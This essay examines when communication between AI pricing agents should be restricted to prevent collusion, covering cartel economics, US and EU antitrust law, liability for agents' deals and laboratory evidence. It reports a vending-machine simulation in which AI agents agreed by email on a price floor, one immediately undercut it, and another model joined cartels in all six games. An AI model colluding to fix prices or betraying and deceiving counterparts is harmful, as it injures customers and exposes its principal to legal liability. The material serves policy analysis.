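# When communication between AI agents should be restricted to prevent collusion

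## What collusion requires and how agents can coordinate

An AI agent is a program that chooses actions, such as prices, bids or messages, on behalf of a person or firm, called its principal. Firms have let software adjust their prices for years. Newer agents also write emails, negotiate with suppliers and work out for themselves how to reach the principal's goal. When rival sellers each use such an agent, the agents may end up keeping prices high together instead of competing, at customers' expense. One response is to restrict what the agents can communicate to one another. Whether that would work depends on what a cartel needs to function and how much of that comes from communication.

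In a July 2026 simulation, Andon Labs, a company that tests AI models by having them run businesses, put three models in charge of competing vending machines on a San Francisco street: Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The agents could email one another. All three bought drinks at $1.50 a bottle, and Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, according to Reece (2026), quoting the news site TechCrunch. The others agreed, and Sol immediately cut its own price to $2.14. Opus's water sales fell to zero overnight, according to Сизов (2026), in *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом*, a Ukrainian account of the run. Opus sent Sol an angry email and later matched the $2.14 price. Sol then complained to the simulated management and demanded a penalty for Opus. Management never intervened, and every email to it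 received the same automated reply, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026).

Opus 5 proposed or joined price cartels in all six games it played, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026), though its successor, Opus 5.5, never took part in one.

Principals already give agents similar powers outside simulations. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), a Claude model ran a real shop in the company's office, and its written instructions made it the owner and told it to generate profits. A co-founder of Andon Labs told Fortune (2026) that AI agents now run real businesses, hiring staff and managing supply chains. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes Delta Airlines' announcement that generative AI determines part of its domestic fares.

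### High prices and enforced prices

Collusion is coordination among rivals that harms customers or others and that lasts because members who cheat suffer for it. It is explicit if the rivals reach it by communicating about terms, as the vending agents did. It is tacit if they reach it only by observing and responding to one another's market behaviour. Tacit collusion is called collusion because its results can look like those of a cartel. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003) stresses that it need not involve any communication.

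A high price does not by itself establish collusion of either kind. A price is supracompetitive if it is above the competitive price, at which no firm would gain by changing its own price alone (the Nash equilibrium of a one-period market). Firms can set supracompetitive prices without colluding, because they hold mistaken beliefs about their rivals or make errors. *Regulating Collusion* (Chassang and Ortner, 2022) also points to the Diamond paradox, in which every seller may charge the monopoly price while considering only today's profit, because customers find it costly to shop around. No seller in such a market is enforcing the high price, so restricting communication between sellers would not lower it.

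A scheme of reward and punishment sets collusion apart. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence*, test for such a scheme using criteria from the game theorists James Friedman and Dilip Abreu. The scheme must prescribe a path of prices, respond to departures from that path, and make departing unprofitable. Even if a rival drops its price after a cut and later raises it again, the cut may still have been profitable. Evidence on whether learning algorithms meet all three criteria is mixed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found profitable deviations in nearly every pair of agents they trained, whereas Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, found effective punishment of one-period cuts in 36% of simulations with a different algorithm.

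### When a cartel holds

Whether cheating pays depends on three amounts of profit per period. Competitive profit (N) is what each firm earns at the competitive price. Cartel profit (C) is what each member earns at the price the cartel chooses. The cartel may charge the monopoly price and divide the monopoly profit, which is the most that all the firms could earn together, or it may settle for a lower price. Deviation profit (D) is what one member earns in a period when it undercuts the others and they still charge the cartel price. D is larger than C, and C is larger than N.

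The firms also need to care about the future. The discount factor, δ, measures how much: a dollar of profit next period is worth δ dollars now, where δ lies between 0 and 1. Suppose that if anyone cheats, all firms go back to the competitive price for good. A member that keeps to the cartel price then earns

C + δC + δ²C + … = C / (1 − δ)

and a member that cheats earns

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN / (1 − δ).

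The cartel holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) gives C ≥ (1 − δ)D + δN, and rearranging gives

**δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N).**

The numerator is the one-time gain from cheating. The denominator is the fall in profit from the period of cheating to the periods of punishment. If the deviation profit is 16, the cartel profit 10 and the competitive profit 4, the threshold is (16 − 10) / (16 − 4) = 0.5. At a discount factor of 0.5, a firm is indifferent because colluding and cheating are both worth 20. At 0.9, colluding is worth 100 and cheating 52. At 0.3, colluding is worth about 14.3 and cheating about 17.7.

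A cartel is harder to sustain with more members, because each has a smaller share to lose and more customers to take from the others. For identical products and equal shares, Ivaldi and colleagues derive a threshold of 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of firms. This is 0.5 for two firms and about 0.67 for three. The vending machines come close to this case. If every customer buys from the cheapest machine, a seller charging the agreed $2.15 earns 65 cents on a third of the bottles. A seller that cuts its price to $2.14 earns 64 cents on all of them, which nearly triples its profit.

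Real firms usually exceed such thresholds easily. Ivaldi and colleagues show that, for a firm with free access to credit and no risk, δ equals 1/(1 + R), where R is the interest rate per period. At 5% a year, a seller that changes its price daily has a δ of about 0.9999. The vending cartel still collapsed within a day, probably in part because of the contest itself. Andon Labs told each model to make more money than the other models, and a price floor that enriches all three equally doesn't help any of them do that. Sellers who want profit for its own sake have better reasons to keep to a price agreement, so the quick betrayal is weak evidence that cartels of agents will collapse without outside intervention.

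The formula also assumes that the other sellers notice a price cut after one period. If cheating goes unnoticed for k periods, the cheat collects D in each of them and the condition becomes δᵏ ≥ (D − C) / (D − N). With the profits above and a δ of 0.95, a common setting in pricing simulations, the cartel survives a delay of 13 periods and fails at 14. Information that helps sellers detect cuts sooner can therefore sustain a cartel even if it contains no proposal or promise. Similarly, in the model of Keppo and colleagues, a seller with poor data cannot reliably detect a rival's cut, so its threat to answer one is not credible and collusion requires more patience.

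### Four tasks and five channels

The condition says when a cartel can last. It does not say how one starts, and Ivaldi and colleagues concede that theory has little to offer on whether a given industry will coordinate, or at what price. The members have four tasks to get through:

1. Choose terms, such as a minimum price, a division of customers or a rota for winning bids.
2. Gain assurance that the others will go along, because a firm that raises its price alone loses sales.
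3. Notice cheating.
4. Punish it. The punishment has to cost the cheat more than the cheating earned, and the other members must find it worth carrying out when the time comes.

A channel is any route by which one agent's information or intentions can reach and influence another agent. Five channels matter for pricing, and they differ in the tasks they serve.

| Channel | Choosing terms | Gaining assurance | Noticing cheating | Punishing |
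|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct messages | Well: an agent can name a price | Partly: promises may be false | Poorly: a cheat can lie | Threats only |
| Prices that rivals can see | Slowly, by trial and imitation | Slowly, by raising a price and waiting | Well | Well: a price cut is the punishment |
| Public announcements | Partly: an agent can propose but not bargain | Partly: all rivals hear the same statement | Poorly | Threats only |
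| Exchanged data | Partly: data show which price would suit everyone | Partly | Well, secret discounts included | Partly: data show whom to punish |
| Common intermediary | Well: it can recommend or set prices for all | Well: it can tell each client that rivals take part | Well: it holds every client's data | Possibly, if it controls the prices |

Direct messages help most with the first two tasks. Chassang and Ortner find it somewhat surprising that firms do not collude tacitly more often, which they attribute to the high cost of miscoordination. They add that laboratory experiments have shown how much communication helps people establish cooperation. Visible prices help most with the last two tasks. The vending run used both messages and prices. The agents proposed and accepted the deal by email, and Opus later detected the betrayal from its lost sales and retaliated by cutting its own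 price. A ban on email would have blocked the proposal but left the agents able to detect betrayal and retaliate.

Public announcements reach investors and customers as well as rivals, so firms have a legitimate reason to make them. According to research by the economist Joseph Harrington, described by Chassang and Ortner, companies have used earnings calls, in which managers discuss results with investors, to pass collusive plans to competitors.

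Information exchange is the passing of commercial data between rivals, directly or through a third party. It raises concern when the data is competitively sensitive, meaning that it is not public and helps rivals predict one another's conduct. Such data can include current prices or planned output. For example, a seller can learn about a rival's private discount to a large customer from transaction records, but can learn little about it from list prices on a website.

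A common intermediary, a third party that serves several rivals, such as a provider of pricing software, can assure each client that the others will go along without any contact between them. In an American case from 1939, the intermediary was a cinema chain, Interstate Circuit. Its manager wrote to film distributors to demand restrictions on cheaper, second-run cinemas, and each copy of the letter named all the distributors as addressees, so every distributor could see that its rivals had received the same demand. A shared AI model may align rivals with even less contact, since agents that run on the same model may react to a market in the same way without exchanging data.

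### Two kinds of pricing agent

Much of the research on pricing agents uses Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates the long-run value of each action in each situation. In the standard set-up, which Lopes de Moraes and De Losso replicate, two sellers each choose among 15 prices, and the situation is the pair of prices from the previous period. Each agent therefore has a table of 3,375 estimates, covering 15 prices in each of 225 situations. Each period, the agent picks the price with the highest estimate, or sometimes a random price, and observes its profit. It then replaces the old estimate with 0.85 times that estimate plus 0.15 times a new one. The new estimate is the profit just earned plus 0.95 times the highest estimate in the situation that follows. The random choices fade out over the two million periods of training. The agent has no instructions about rivals and can send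 messages only through its price. Its table can hold a rule such as "after a cut by the rival, cut too", but whether training ever produces a rule that deters price cuts is an open question.

An LLM agent runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, and its principal steers it with written instructions. A typical prompt supplies past prices and profits and asks for the next price. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) includes a prompt that makes it the agent's top priority to "set prices which maximizes the user's profit in the long run". The phrase "in the long run" acts like a high discount factor, and Keppo and colleagues likewise vary their agents' patience by changing the time horizon in the prompt. An LLM agent does not need millions of practice rounds. Its training text includes textbook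 accounts of oligopoly, so it may start out with information about price wars and why sellers avoid them. If it has an email account, it can also propose terms in plain English.

### The two main prohibitions

Section 1 of the US Sherman Act of 1890 outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade or commerce". Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements between firms, decisions by trade associations and concerted practices that have the object or effect of restricting competition. In a concerted practice, firms knowingly cooperate instead of facing the risks of competition, but without reaching an agreement. Both provisions require joint conduct, so neither covers high prices that firms reach independently.

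American courts condemn some agreements between competitors outright, or per se, such as price-fixing and bid-rigging. Fair prices are no defence. Chassang and Ortner cite the Addyston Pipe case of 1899, in which a cartel tried that argument before the Supreme Court and lost. Offenders also risk criminal prosecution, with fines of up to $100 million for a company and up to ten years in prison for an individual. Courts judge other conduct under the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. EU law similarly distinguishes restrictions by object, where the authority need not prove any effect on the market, from restrictions by effect, where it must. Unlike the American per se rule, EU law lets firms argue that even a restriction by object brings benefits that justify it, although they seldom succeed.

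If three human shopkeepers had agreed by email to sell no bottle below $2.15, they would have broken the law in both the United States and Europe, even if one of them broke the agreement the same day. If they had exchanged sales data instead, the legality would usually depend on what data they shared and how the exchange affected prices.

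## Where antitrust law separates agreement from parallel conduct

Suppose the three shopkeepers had never written to one another. One raised the price of a bottle to $2.15, the other two saw it and followed, and nobody has cut the price since, because each expects the others to respond with cuts. Customers pay the same price as under the email deal, but these shopkeepers have broken neither American nor European law. As Chassang and Ortner explain, economists define collusion by what sellers do, while lawyers ask how the sellers came to do it. Harrington calls the resulting gap the "conscious parallelism loophole".

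### Proving an agreement in the United States

Section 1 of the Sherman Act covers contracts, combinations and conspiracies, all of which require an agreement between independent actors, as the antitrust scholar Herbert Hovenkamp wrote in 2026. A seller that decides alone to charge a high price has not made an agreement, even if it counted on its rivals to do the same. In *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007), the U.S. Supreme Court repeated an earlier case's test of whether the conduct came "from independent decision or from an agreement, tacit or express." A tacit agreement in this sense is an actual agreement reached through hints or conduct, whereas what economists call tacit collusion may involve no agreement.

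Courts accept parallel prices as evidence of an agreement, but never as enough on their own, because prices also move together in competitive markets. If the wholesale price of water rises, all three shopkeepers will charge more. A plaintiff therefore needs plus factors, meaning evidence beyond parallel behaviour that points to an agreement.

A lawsuit over the price of text messages shows how much plus factors can prove. Customers sued AT&T, Verizon, Sprint and T-Mobile, which they said sold 90% of American text messaging. Between 2005 and 2008, all four had raised the price of a single message from a usual price of about 5 cents to 20 cents. The customers alleged several plus factors: prices rose while costs fell steeply; the companies suddenly replaced their varied and complicated price plans with a uniform one, then raised prices by a third; and they met in a trade association, where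 they exchanged price information. In 2010 the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court based in Chicago, let the case go ahead.

Five years later the customers lost without a trial. Judge Richard Posner, writing for the Seventh Circuit in *In re Text Messaging Antitrust Litigation* (2015), found an innocent explanation just as plausible as collusion. Heavy users had moved to monthly bundles, and the remaining customers sent so few messages that they would hardly notice a few extra cents. The companies' prices had not moved together either. For most of the period T-Mobile charged 5 cents less than Sprint, and price increases came long after the association's meetings.

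Posner also listed other kinds of circumstantial evidence, such as market shares that never change, or sellers who compete hard on everything except price. He wrote that all of this evidence fits tacit collusion as well as explicit collusion. Economic plus factors can therefore help a court tell collusion from competition, but they are much less useful for telling whether sellers agreed or merely watched and followed one another.

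Messages can help separate agreement from parallel conduct if rivals sent them to each other. The customers in the text-messaging case relied on two emails in which a T-Mobile employee complained to a colleague about the price increases and called the latest one "colusive" [sic]. But the employee had also written that the other companies were raising prices and "that doesn't mean we have to follow", which Posner took as a sign that T-Mobile had not promised to follow. The vending agents' emails would have been far stronger evidence, because one seller named a price to its rivals and they accepted it. By the same reasoning, if an LLM agent writes in its private notes that it is "colluding" while it only watches rivals' prices, the notes describe lawful conduct.

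American courts once required less evidence of an agreement than they do now. Chassang and Ortner describe *American Tobacco* (1946), in which the three largest cigarette makers had charged nearly identical prices from 1928 to 1940. The companies lost even though nobody produced an express agreement. In recent decades, according to Harrington, plaintiffs who persuade a court have almost always had evidence of "an overt act of communication".

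Customers seldom have such evidence when they sue, because it is in the sellers' files. They can demand those files only in discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. *Twombly* made discovery harder to reach. Telephone and internet customers had sued four regional companies that allegedly controlled at least 90% of local telephone service in the 48 contiguous states. The companies had stayed out of one another's territories, and the head of one had said that entering a rival's territory might earn "a quick dollar but that doesn't make it right". The Supreme Court held that the case should be dismissed. It required a complaint to state enough facts, which the judge assumes to be true, to suggest that the companies agreed, and held that parallel conduct and a bare assertion of conspiracy are not enough.

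The Court set this bar largely because discovery in an antitrust case can be so expensive that defendants settle weak claims to avoid it. Complaints can still meet it. Both sides in *Twombly* accepted that "complex and historically unprecedented changes in pricing structure", made by several competitors at once for no other apparent reason, would support a claim, and the text-messaging complaint was also sufficient. But customers who can see only that rival agents charge similar prices will rarely get to obtain the agents' message logs.

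### Proposals that nobody accepts

An unanswered proposal is not an agreement, so Section 1 does not cover it. The US government has two other ways to pursue the sender. One is Section 2 of the Sherman Act, which prohibits attempts to monopolize. In 1982 Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, called the head of Braniff, a rival, and proposed that both airlines raise fares by 20%. The head of Braniff recorded the call and gave the tape to the government. In 1984 a federal appeals court held that the proposal alone could be attempted monopolization, because the two airlines together dominated routes from Dallas–Fort Worth. Three sellers of bottled water in a large city would not dominate their market in this way.

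The other way is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair methods of competition and does not require an agreement. The commission has used it against several firms that invited rivals to collude. Most of these cases ended in settlements, so courts have had little chance to rule on this use of Section 5.

Rivals can also accept a proposal without replying. The film distributors in the *Interstate Circuit* case did so by imposing the restrictions demanded in the cinema chain's letter. The Supreme Court found it sufficient that they joined in "knowing that concerted action was contemplated and invited", even without proof that they had agreed among themselves. If Sol had emailed its proposal, received no answer, and found both rivals charging $2.15 the next morning, a plaintiff could argue that they had accepted by their conduct. If the rivals had not changed their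 prices, Section 1 would not apply.

This gap matters more for agents than for executives. Crandall risked his career on one telephone call, but an agent can send a proposal to every rival every day with almost no effort or risk. A rule that covers only accepted proposals gives it no reason to stop.

### Concerted practices in Europe

Under the leading European cases, a concerted practice requires little contact between companies. On 13 June 2001, representatives of the five companies with mobile networks in the Netherlands met and discussed, among other things, a cut from about 1 September in the standard payments to dealers who signed up subscribers. Confidential information also came up. The Dutch competition authority fined all five companies. They challenged the decision in court, and the Dutch judges asked the EU's highest court whether one meeting could be enough for a concerted practice.

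In *T-Mobile v NMa* (2009), the European Court of Justice said that each firm must decide independently how it will act on the market. Firms may "adapt themselves intelligently" to what competitors do or will probably do. But they may not have direct or indirect contact that influences a competitor's conduct or reveals their own plans to it, if the object or effect is to create abnormal conditions of competition.

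A concerted practice has three parts: the firms concert with one another, they then act on the market, and the first causes the second. Causation would usually be the hardest part to prove, so the court presumes that a firm that receives information from competitors and stays in the market has used it, unless the firm proves otherwise. The court rejected the mobile companies' argument that this presumption made sense only for firms that met regularly, because firms that want to coordinate a single change may need only one meeting, even though a complicated cartel may need many.

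It also did not matter that the companies had discussed dealers' pay rather than consumer prices. An exchange has an anticompetitive object if it can remove uncertainty about when, how far and in what way a competitor will change its conduct. One email from an agent telling a competitor the date and size of a price increase could therefore put the agent's principal in breach, without proof of any effect on the market.

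*Eturas* (2016) extended these principles to a message that no competitor had sent. Eturas, a Lithuanian company, ran an online booking system for travel agencies. On 25 August 2009, its director sent at least one agency an email entitled "Vote" about lowering the discount on online bookings. Two days later, at 12:20 pm, the system's administrator announced through its internal mailbox that from 2 pm the system would cut any discount above 3% to 3%, which would help to "normalise the conditions of competition". Agencies could still give larger discounts, but only with extra technical steps. The Lithuanian competition authority found that 30 agencies had taken part in a concerted practice and fined all of them except the one that had reported it. Some agencies said they had never read the notice.

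According to the European court's answer, reproduced in EU Law Radar's *Case C-74/14, Eturas*, an agency that knew of the notice and did not object may be presumed to have joined the practice. But under the presumption of innocence, a court cannot infer that an agency knew merely because the administrator sent the notice. The court needs other consistent evidence, and the agency must have a realistic chance to rebut it, for instance by showing that it never opened the message. If the agency did not know, the technical cap on its discounts does not by itself make it a participant.

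An agency that knew of the notice could avoid liability by publicly distancing itself from the practice, reporting it to the authorities, or showing that it had systematically given discounts above 3%. Firms at a cartel meeting normally have to make their objection known to the others present, but these agencies could not tell who else had received the notice, so a clear objection to the administrator could be enough. The Lithuanian court then had to apply these rules to the individual agencies, which the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) described as perhaps the harder task.

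EU law therefore goes further than American law in two situations that agents could easily create. Suppose Sol writes, "I will charge $2.15 from tomorrow," nobody replies, and all three sellers charge $2.15. In Europe, rivals who knew of the message and kept selling would have to show that they distanced themselves from it or ignored it. In the United States, the plaintiff would have to produce evidence that tends to rule out independent decisions. *Interstate Circuit* would help the plaintiff, but a single line about one seller's own price is a weaker invitation than the demand in that case, which was sent to named competitors.

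The second situation is an exchange of plans with no visible effect on prices. An EU authority can act against the exchange if it could have removed uncertainty about the rivals' intentions. An American court would usually examine a bare exchange of information under the rule of reason and ask about its effects. Neither EU nor American law covers agents that send nothing and respond only to the prices they can see.

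### Should tacit collusion stay lawful?

American scholars have argued since the 1960s about whether antitrust law should treat parallel pricing as an agreement. Donald Turner, a Harvard law professor, wrote in 1962 that "mere interdependence of basic price decisions is not conspiracy", a line the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in *Twombly*. Turner's main objection concerned the remedy. A seller with few rivals has to consider how they will respond to its price. A court that found it guilty for doing so would have to order it to ignore them, and no sensible business could obey. According to Chassang and Ortner, Stephen Breyer took the same view as a judge. He called this kind of pricing undesirable but thought it nearly impossible to devise a remedy that courts could enforce.

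Posner answered in 1969 that a seller that raises its price in the hope that others will follow is making an offer, which rivals accept by following, so their conduct can count as an agreement under Section 1. According to *Solving the Oligopoly Problem*, he proposed that courts use economic evidence to find collusion, tacit or explicit, and then apply the ordinary penalties. Fines and damages would give sellers a reason to stop, so judges would not have to supervise prices.

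By 2015 Posner had changed his mind. In the text-messaging opinion, he noted that Louis Kaplow of Harvard wants tacit collusion to count as a violation of the Sherman Act, and replied that this is not the law and "probably shouldn't be". He reasoned that sellers would have trouble knowing what price was safe. A seller might have to prove that its price covered only its costs and a reasonable profit, which would turn antitrust law into price regulation. A newcomer that charged the going price might also be guilty, so the rule could discourage new competitors from entering and bringing prices down.

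Turner was right that no court can order sellers to ignore their rivals, since sellers take account of one another even at the competitive price. But a court could prohibit a firm from holding back a price cut only out of fear of punishment, when the cut would raise its current profit. Chassang and Ortner call a firm competitive if its price maximises its current profit, given its rivals' prices. The cartel member in the earlier numerical example fails this test. It earns 10 a period when a price cut would bring it 16, and it holds back only because of the punishment that would follow. This ban would not require anyone to ignore a competitor. It would also spare many of the newcomers Posner worried about, because a small entrant that can sell everything it makes at the going price gains nothing from a cut.

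The harder problem is proof, which counts against the younger Posner. Someone has to show that the 16 was available, which requires good estimates of costs and demand. Sellers also misjudge their rivals, and some accept low profits now to gain experience. In the text-messaging case, four companies with most of the market quadrupled a typical price while their costs fell, and an experienced antitrust judge still found an innocent explanation plausible. If economic evidence alone were enough, the case would have become a contest between experts with triple damages at stake, and some sellers would avoid lawful price changes to stay out of court.

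Software weakens Turner's argument more than it weakens this one. A court cannot make a manager forget how rivals reacted last time, but it can order a firm to keep rivals' past prices out of its pricing program, or have experts test how the program responds to a price cut. Such an order would be easier to enforce against a Q-learning agent than against an LLM agent, because experts can read the Q-learning agent's table. Courts could reasonably treat tacit collusion by programs more strictly than tacit collusion by people, but no American or European court has done so.

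### When two agents agree and no person knows

In the first prosecutions involving pricing software, people had made the agreement. David Topkins, who sold posters on Amazon's American marketplace, agreed on prices with other sellers and wrote code that set prices to match. He pleaded guilty to price-fixing in 2015. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) describes a similar British case from 2016, in which two sellers of posters on Amazon agreed not to undercut each other and used repricing software to keep to the agreement. Both cases were legally simple because the sellers would have been guilty even if they had changed every price by hand.

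The vending agents' case differs because no person proposed, accepted or knew of the $2.15 floor. If the agents had been selling to real customers, a prosecutor would have had to show that their principals had made an agreement.

American companies are liable when employees break antitrust law on the job, even if the employees disobeyed orders. In *United States v. Hilton Hotels* (1972), a federal appeals court upheld the company's conviction although its purchasing agent had disobeyed instructions by joining a boycott. But the purchasing agent was a person who knew what the agreement was. Hovenkamp writes that algorithmic collusion requires human participation and that "liability depends on what the human participants agreed to do". All of Hovenkamp's examples involve people who agreed to something, such as supplying data to a software company or charging the prices it recommended. On this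 view, two firms whose AI agents secretly fix a price may have no agreement between them.

Contract law, however, suggests that a deal between AI agents can count as an agreement between their firms. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law that nearly every American state has adopted, provides that the parties' electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual was aware of what they did. Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits every contract in restraint of trade. If a firm is bound when its agent orders 10,000 bottles from a supplier, it is hard to see why the firm would not also be party to the agreement when the same agent promises a rival not to sell them below $2.15. This argument seems stronger for civil damages than for criminal prosecution, where the government must also prove intent. No American court has ruled on it. The recent software cases, such as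 *Gibson v. Cendyn* (2025), concern hotels that used the same pricing program, not agents that negotiated with one another.

The nearest European precedent involves a human contractor. In *VM Remonts* (2016), three companies bid for a public contract in Latvia, and one hired an outside contractor to help with its bid. According to Wolters Kluwer, the contractor used its client's bid to prepare the other two companies' bids, without telling the client. Latvia's competition authority punished all three bidders, but a regional court cleared the client, as the law firm Steptoe recounts. Latvia's Supreme Court then asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the client was liable.

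A company is automatically liable for its employees, as Eubelius' *An undertaking is not automatically liable for violations of competition law* (2016) explains, but not for an independent contractor. It answers for a contractor's collusion in any one of three situations:

1. The contractor was in fact acting under the company's direction or control.
2. The company knew what its competitors and the contractor were trying to do, and meant to contribute.
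3. The company could reasonably have foreseen their conduct and was prepared to accept the risk.

Advocate General Wathelet, the court's adviser in the case, had proposed a stricter rule. According to Sanchez-Graells in *CJEU rejected AG Wathelet's proposal for vicarious liability for agent's behaviour*, the client would have been liable unless it could show that the contractor had exceeded its assignment and that the client itself had taken precautions and reacted properly once it found out.

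For a firm that runs its own agent, the first situation looks decisive. The European Commission's guidelines on cooperation between competitors compare a pricing algorithm to an employee, or to a consultant under the firm's direction, and state that "an algorithm remains under the firm's control". *Agentic AI* (Prompers, Ford and colleagues, April 2026) quotes this passage and concludes that companies generally cannot use algorithms to avoid responsibility. It adds that agents which act with little supervision will shift attention to how a firm designed and oversaw them. The Commission's guidelines do not bind the courts, and no EU court has decided whether an agent that starts a cartel on its own is under anyone's direction.

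If a court treated such an agent as an independent contractor, the third situation would matter most. Sanchez-Graells objects that the court would be speculating, because a client that knows nothing of its contractor's dealings cannot foresee what the other members of a cartel will do, as a company that attends cartel meetings can. The objection is weaker for AI models, because people publish tests of them. A firm that gave Claude Opus 5 an email account and told it to maximise profit could have learned about the model's cartels from Andon Labs' published results. A firm that chose Opus 5.5, which stayed out of cartels, would have a better defence. No court has yet decided whether published tests make an agent's collusion foreseeable.

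Lawyers who have considered the problem expect principals to be liable, but they are describing future law. Christopher Suarez, who has written on agents and competition policy, said in 2025 that agents might one day reach actual anticompetitive agreements and that "we need a liability regime for it", according to PYMNTS's *Agentic AI Raises Alarm Bells for Antitrust Regulators*. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard thinks a court could hold people responsible for failing to stop their agents from colluding by message, a step it calls novel but consistent with existing cases. The firm doubts that current rules are sufficient when agents never communicate, and it cites a 2021 paper in which the British competition authority said its power to act against autonomous tacit collusion was unclear.

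*Eturas* also leaves open whether a firm knows of a message that only its AI agent has read. The travel agencies' liability depended on whether they knew of the notice, and an agency could defend itself by proving that nobody had opened it. An agent opens every message within seconds and may act on it before any employee sees it. If a court counts the agent's reading as the firm's knowledge, the firm will have to object to proposals that no person has read, probably through the agent. If only a person's knowledge counts, firms will have a reason not to read their agents' messages.

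## Direct messages between rivals' agents

Antitrust law treats messages between rivals as the best evidence that they agreed to collude. A ban on messages lowers prices only if the messages help sellers collude, and agents that can see one another's prices may be able to collude without them. Economists have tested whether communication helps human sellers collude in laboratory markets by letting some groups talk and keeping others silent. Tests with LLM agents are newer, and few include a silent group.

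### What talk adds to watching prices

Sellers who are patient enough to sustain one high price can usually sustain many. Three sellers of identical products need a discount factor of at least about 0.67 to sustain any price between cost and the monopoly price, because a higher price raises the gain from cheating and the loss from punishment in the same proportion. If a bottle costs the sellers $1.50 and the monopoly price is $3.00, they have about 150 possible cartel prices, a cent apart. A seller that searches for one by raising its own price and waiting for the others to follow loses sales each time they don't. Sol ended the search by naming $2.15 in an email.

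A message can also persuade a seller that it won't be alone at the higher price. How much this matters depends on patience. Take the profits from the earlier example: 4 at the competitive price, 10 in the cartel and 16 for a firm that undercuts it. Suppose there are two firms, that a firm which raises its price alone sells nothing for one period, and that after any mismatch both charge the competitive price for good. Let p be the chance that the rival raises its price too. At a discount factor of 0.6, raising the price is worth 25 if the rival does the same and 6 if it doesn't, while staying put is worth 22 or 10. Raising the price pays if

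25p + 6(1 − p) ≥ 22p + 10(1 − p), which gives p ≥ 4/7, or about 57%.

At a discount factor of 0.9, the same calculation gives 1/13, or about 8%. Sellers who are barely patient enough to collude therefore need a lot of assurance, and a convincing message could start a cartel that would not otherwise form. Sellers who change prices every day are much more patient than that and should be willing to try colluding even when the odds are poor. A message probably helps them mainly by telling them which price to charge.

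Game theorists call a promise cheap talk when it is free to make and not binding. An agent that plans to undercut its rivals has as much reason to promise to charge $2.15 as one that plans to keep its word, since both gain if their rivals charge more. Threats can be more informative. If an agent writes that it will match any price cut the next day, and matching would be in its interest anyway, its rivals learn what they would lose by cheating.

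Messages may help again after a price war, when the sellers have to raise their prices at about the same time. Whichever goes first loses sales, so it helps to agree on a date. But being able to agree to end a price war could also weaken a cartel. Suppose the two firms in the example always return to the collusive price after one period at the competitive price. Cheating then gains 16 − 10 = 6 immediately and loses 10 − 4 = 6 a period later, which is worth less than 6 today. Cheating is therefore profitable at any discount factor below 1, and the cartel fails. On this reasoning, sellers who can renegotiate should collude less than sellers who can't.

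### People in laboratory markets

In *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, Fonseca and Normann (2012) had people play firms in Bertrand markets, with and without the chance to communicate. In these markets, firms set prices and customers buy from the cheapest, so undercutting was as tempting as it is in the vending machine case. Fonseca and Normann found that communication raised profits whatever the number of firms, and raised them most in medium-sized industries.

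A later experiment helps explain why the smallest markets gained less. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran markets of two, four and six firms that chose how much to produce, with and without written messages. Two firms found it easier to collude tacitly, so messages added less. In large markets, the temptation to cheat probably limits what messages can add. Eight firms selling identical products can sustain collusion only if their discount factor is at least 0.875, and naming a price doesn't lower that threshold. If agents behave like people here, a ban on messages would achieve least in markets with two sellers and more in markets with four or five.

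What people say to one another also affects whether they collude. In *Communication, Renegotiation, and the Scope for Collusion*, Cooper and Kühn (2014) designed a game in which players chose a low, medium or high price, and cooperation was worthwhile only if they shared an understanding that cheating would be punished. Cooper and Kühn estimated the effect of communication from rounds 11 to 20, after the players had gained some experience. Credible threats to punish cheating were the most effective messages, and promises to collude also helped.

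The players needed free text to make such threats. In a 2009 draft, Cooper and Kühn describe a version with a limited set of messages, none of which could express an if-then plan. Collusion jumped at first and then quickly collapsed, whereas with an open chat window it fell at first and later recovered. In the published paper, even when a limited set of messages did allow threats of punishment, players made no credible ones. An LLM agent with an email account can write free text, as the players with the chat window could. If its principal let it send rivals only order quantities and delivery dates through a fixed form, it could not send the kind of message that most helped people collude.

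The experiment also tested the prediction that players would collude less if they could renegotiate after someone cheated, but they colluded more. One possible reason is that an angry message is itself a mild punishment, so a cheater who renegotiates is still punished. Another is that real sellers often stop colluding because of a mistake or misunderstanding, and a cartel lasts longer if it can recover.

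Andres, Bruttel and Friedrichsen (2022), in *How Communication Makes the Difference between a Cartel and Tacit Collusion*, used machine learning to classify the chat messages of firms in a laboratory market. When the experiment included sanctions for cartels, firms were less likely to discuss price-fixing openly and more likely to hint at it. The researchers conclude that this shift adds to the deterrent effect of the sanctions, which implies that hints work less well than open agreements. A rule against explicit price talk can therefore help limit collusion even if sellers partly evade it.

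### An auction with messages switched on and off

The closest equivalent with LLM agents is an experiment in *Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025). Five sellers and five buyers, all running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, traded an unnamed metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. In every round, each seller could ask a price for one lot and each buyer could bid for one. The auction matched the highest bids with the lowest asks, and each pair traded at the midpoint if the bid was at least as high as the ask. Each seller had instructions to secure the most profit for its company by the last round.

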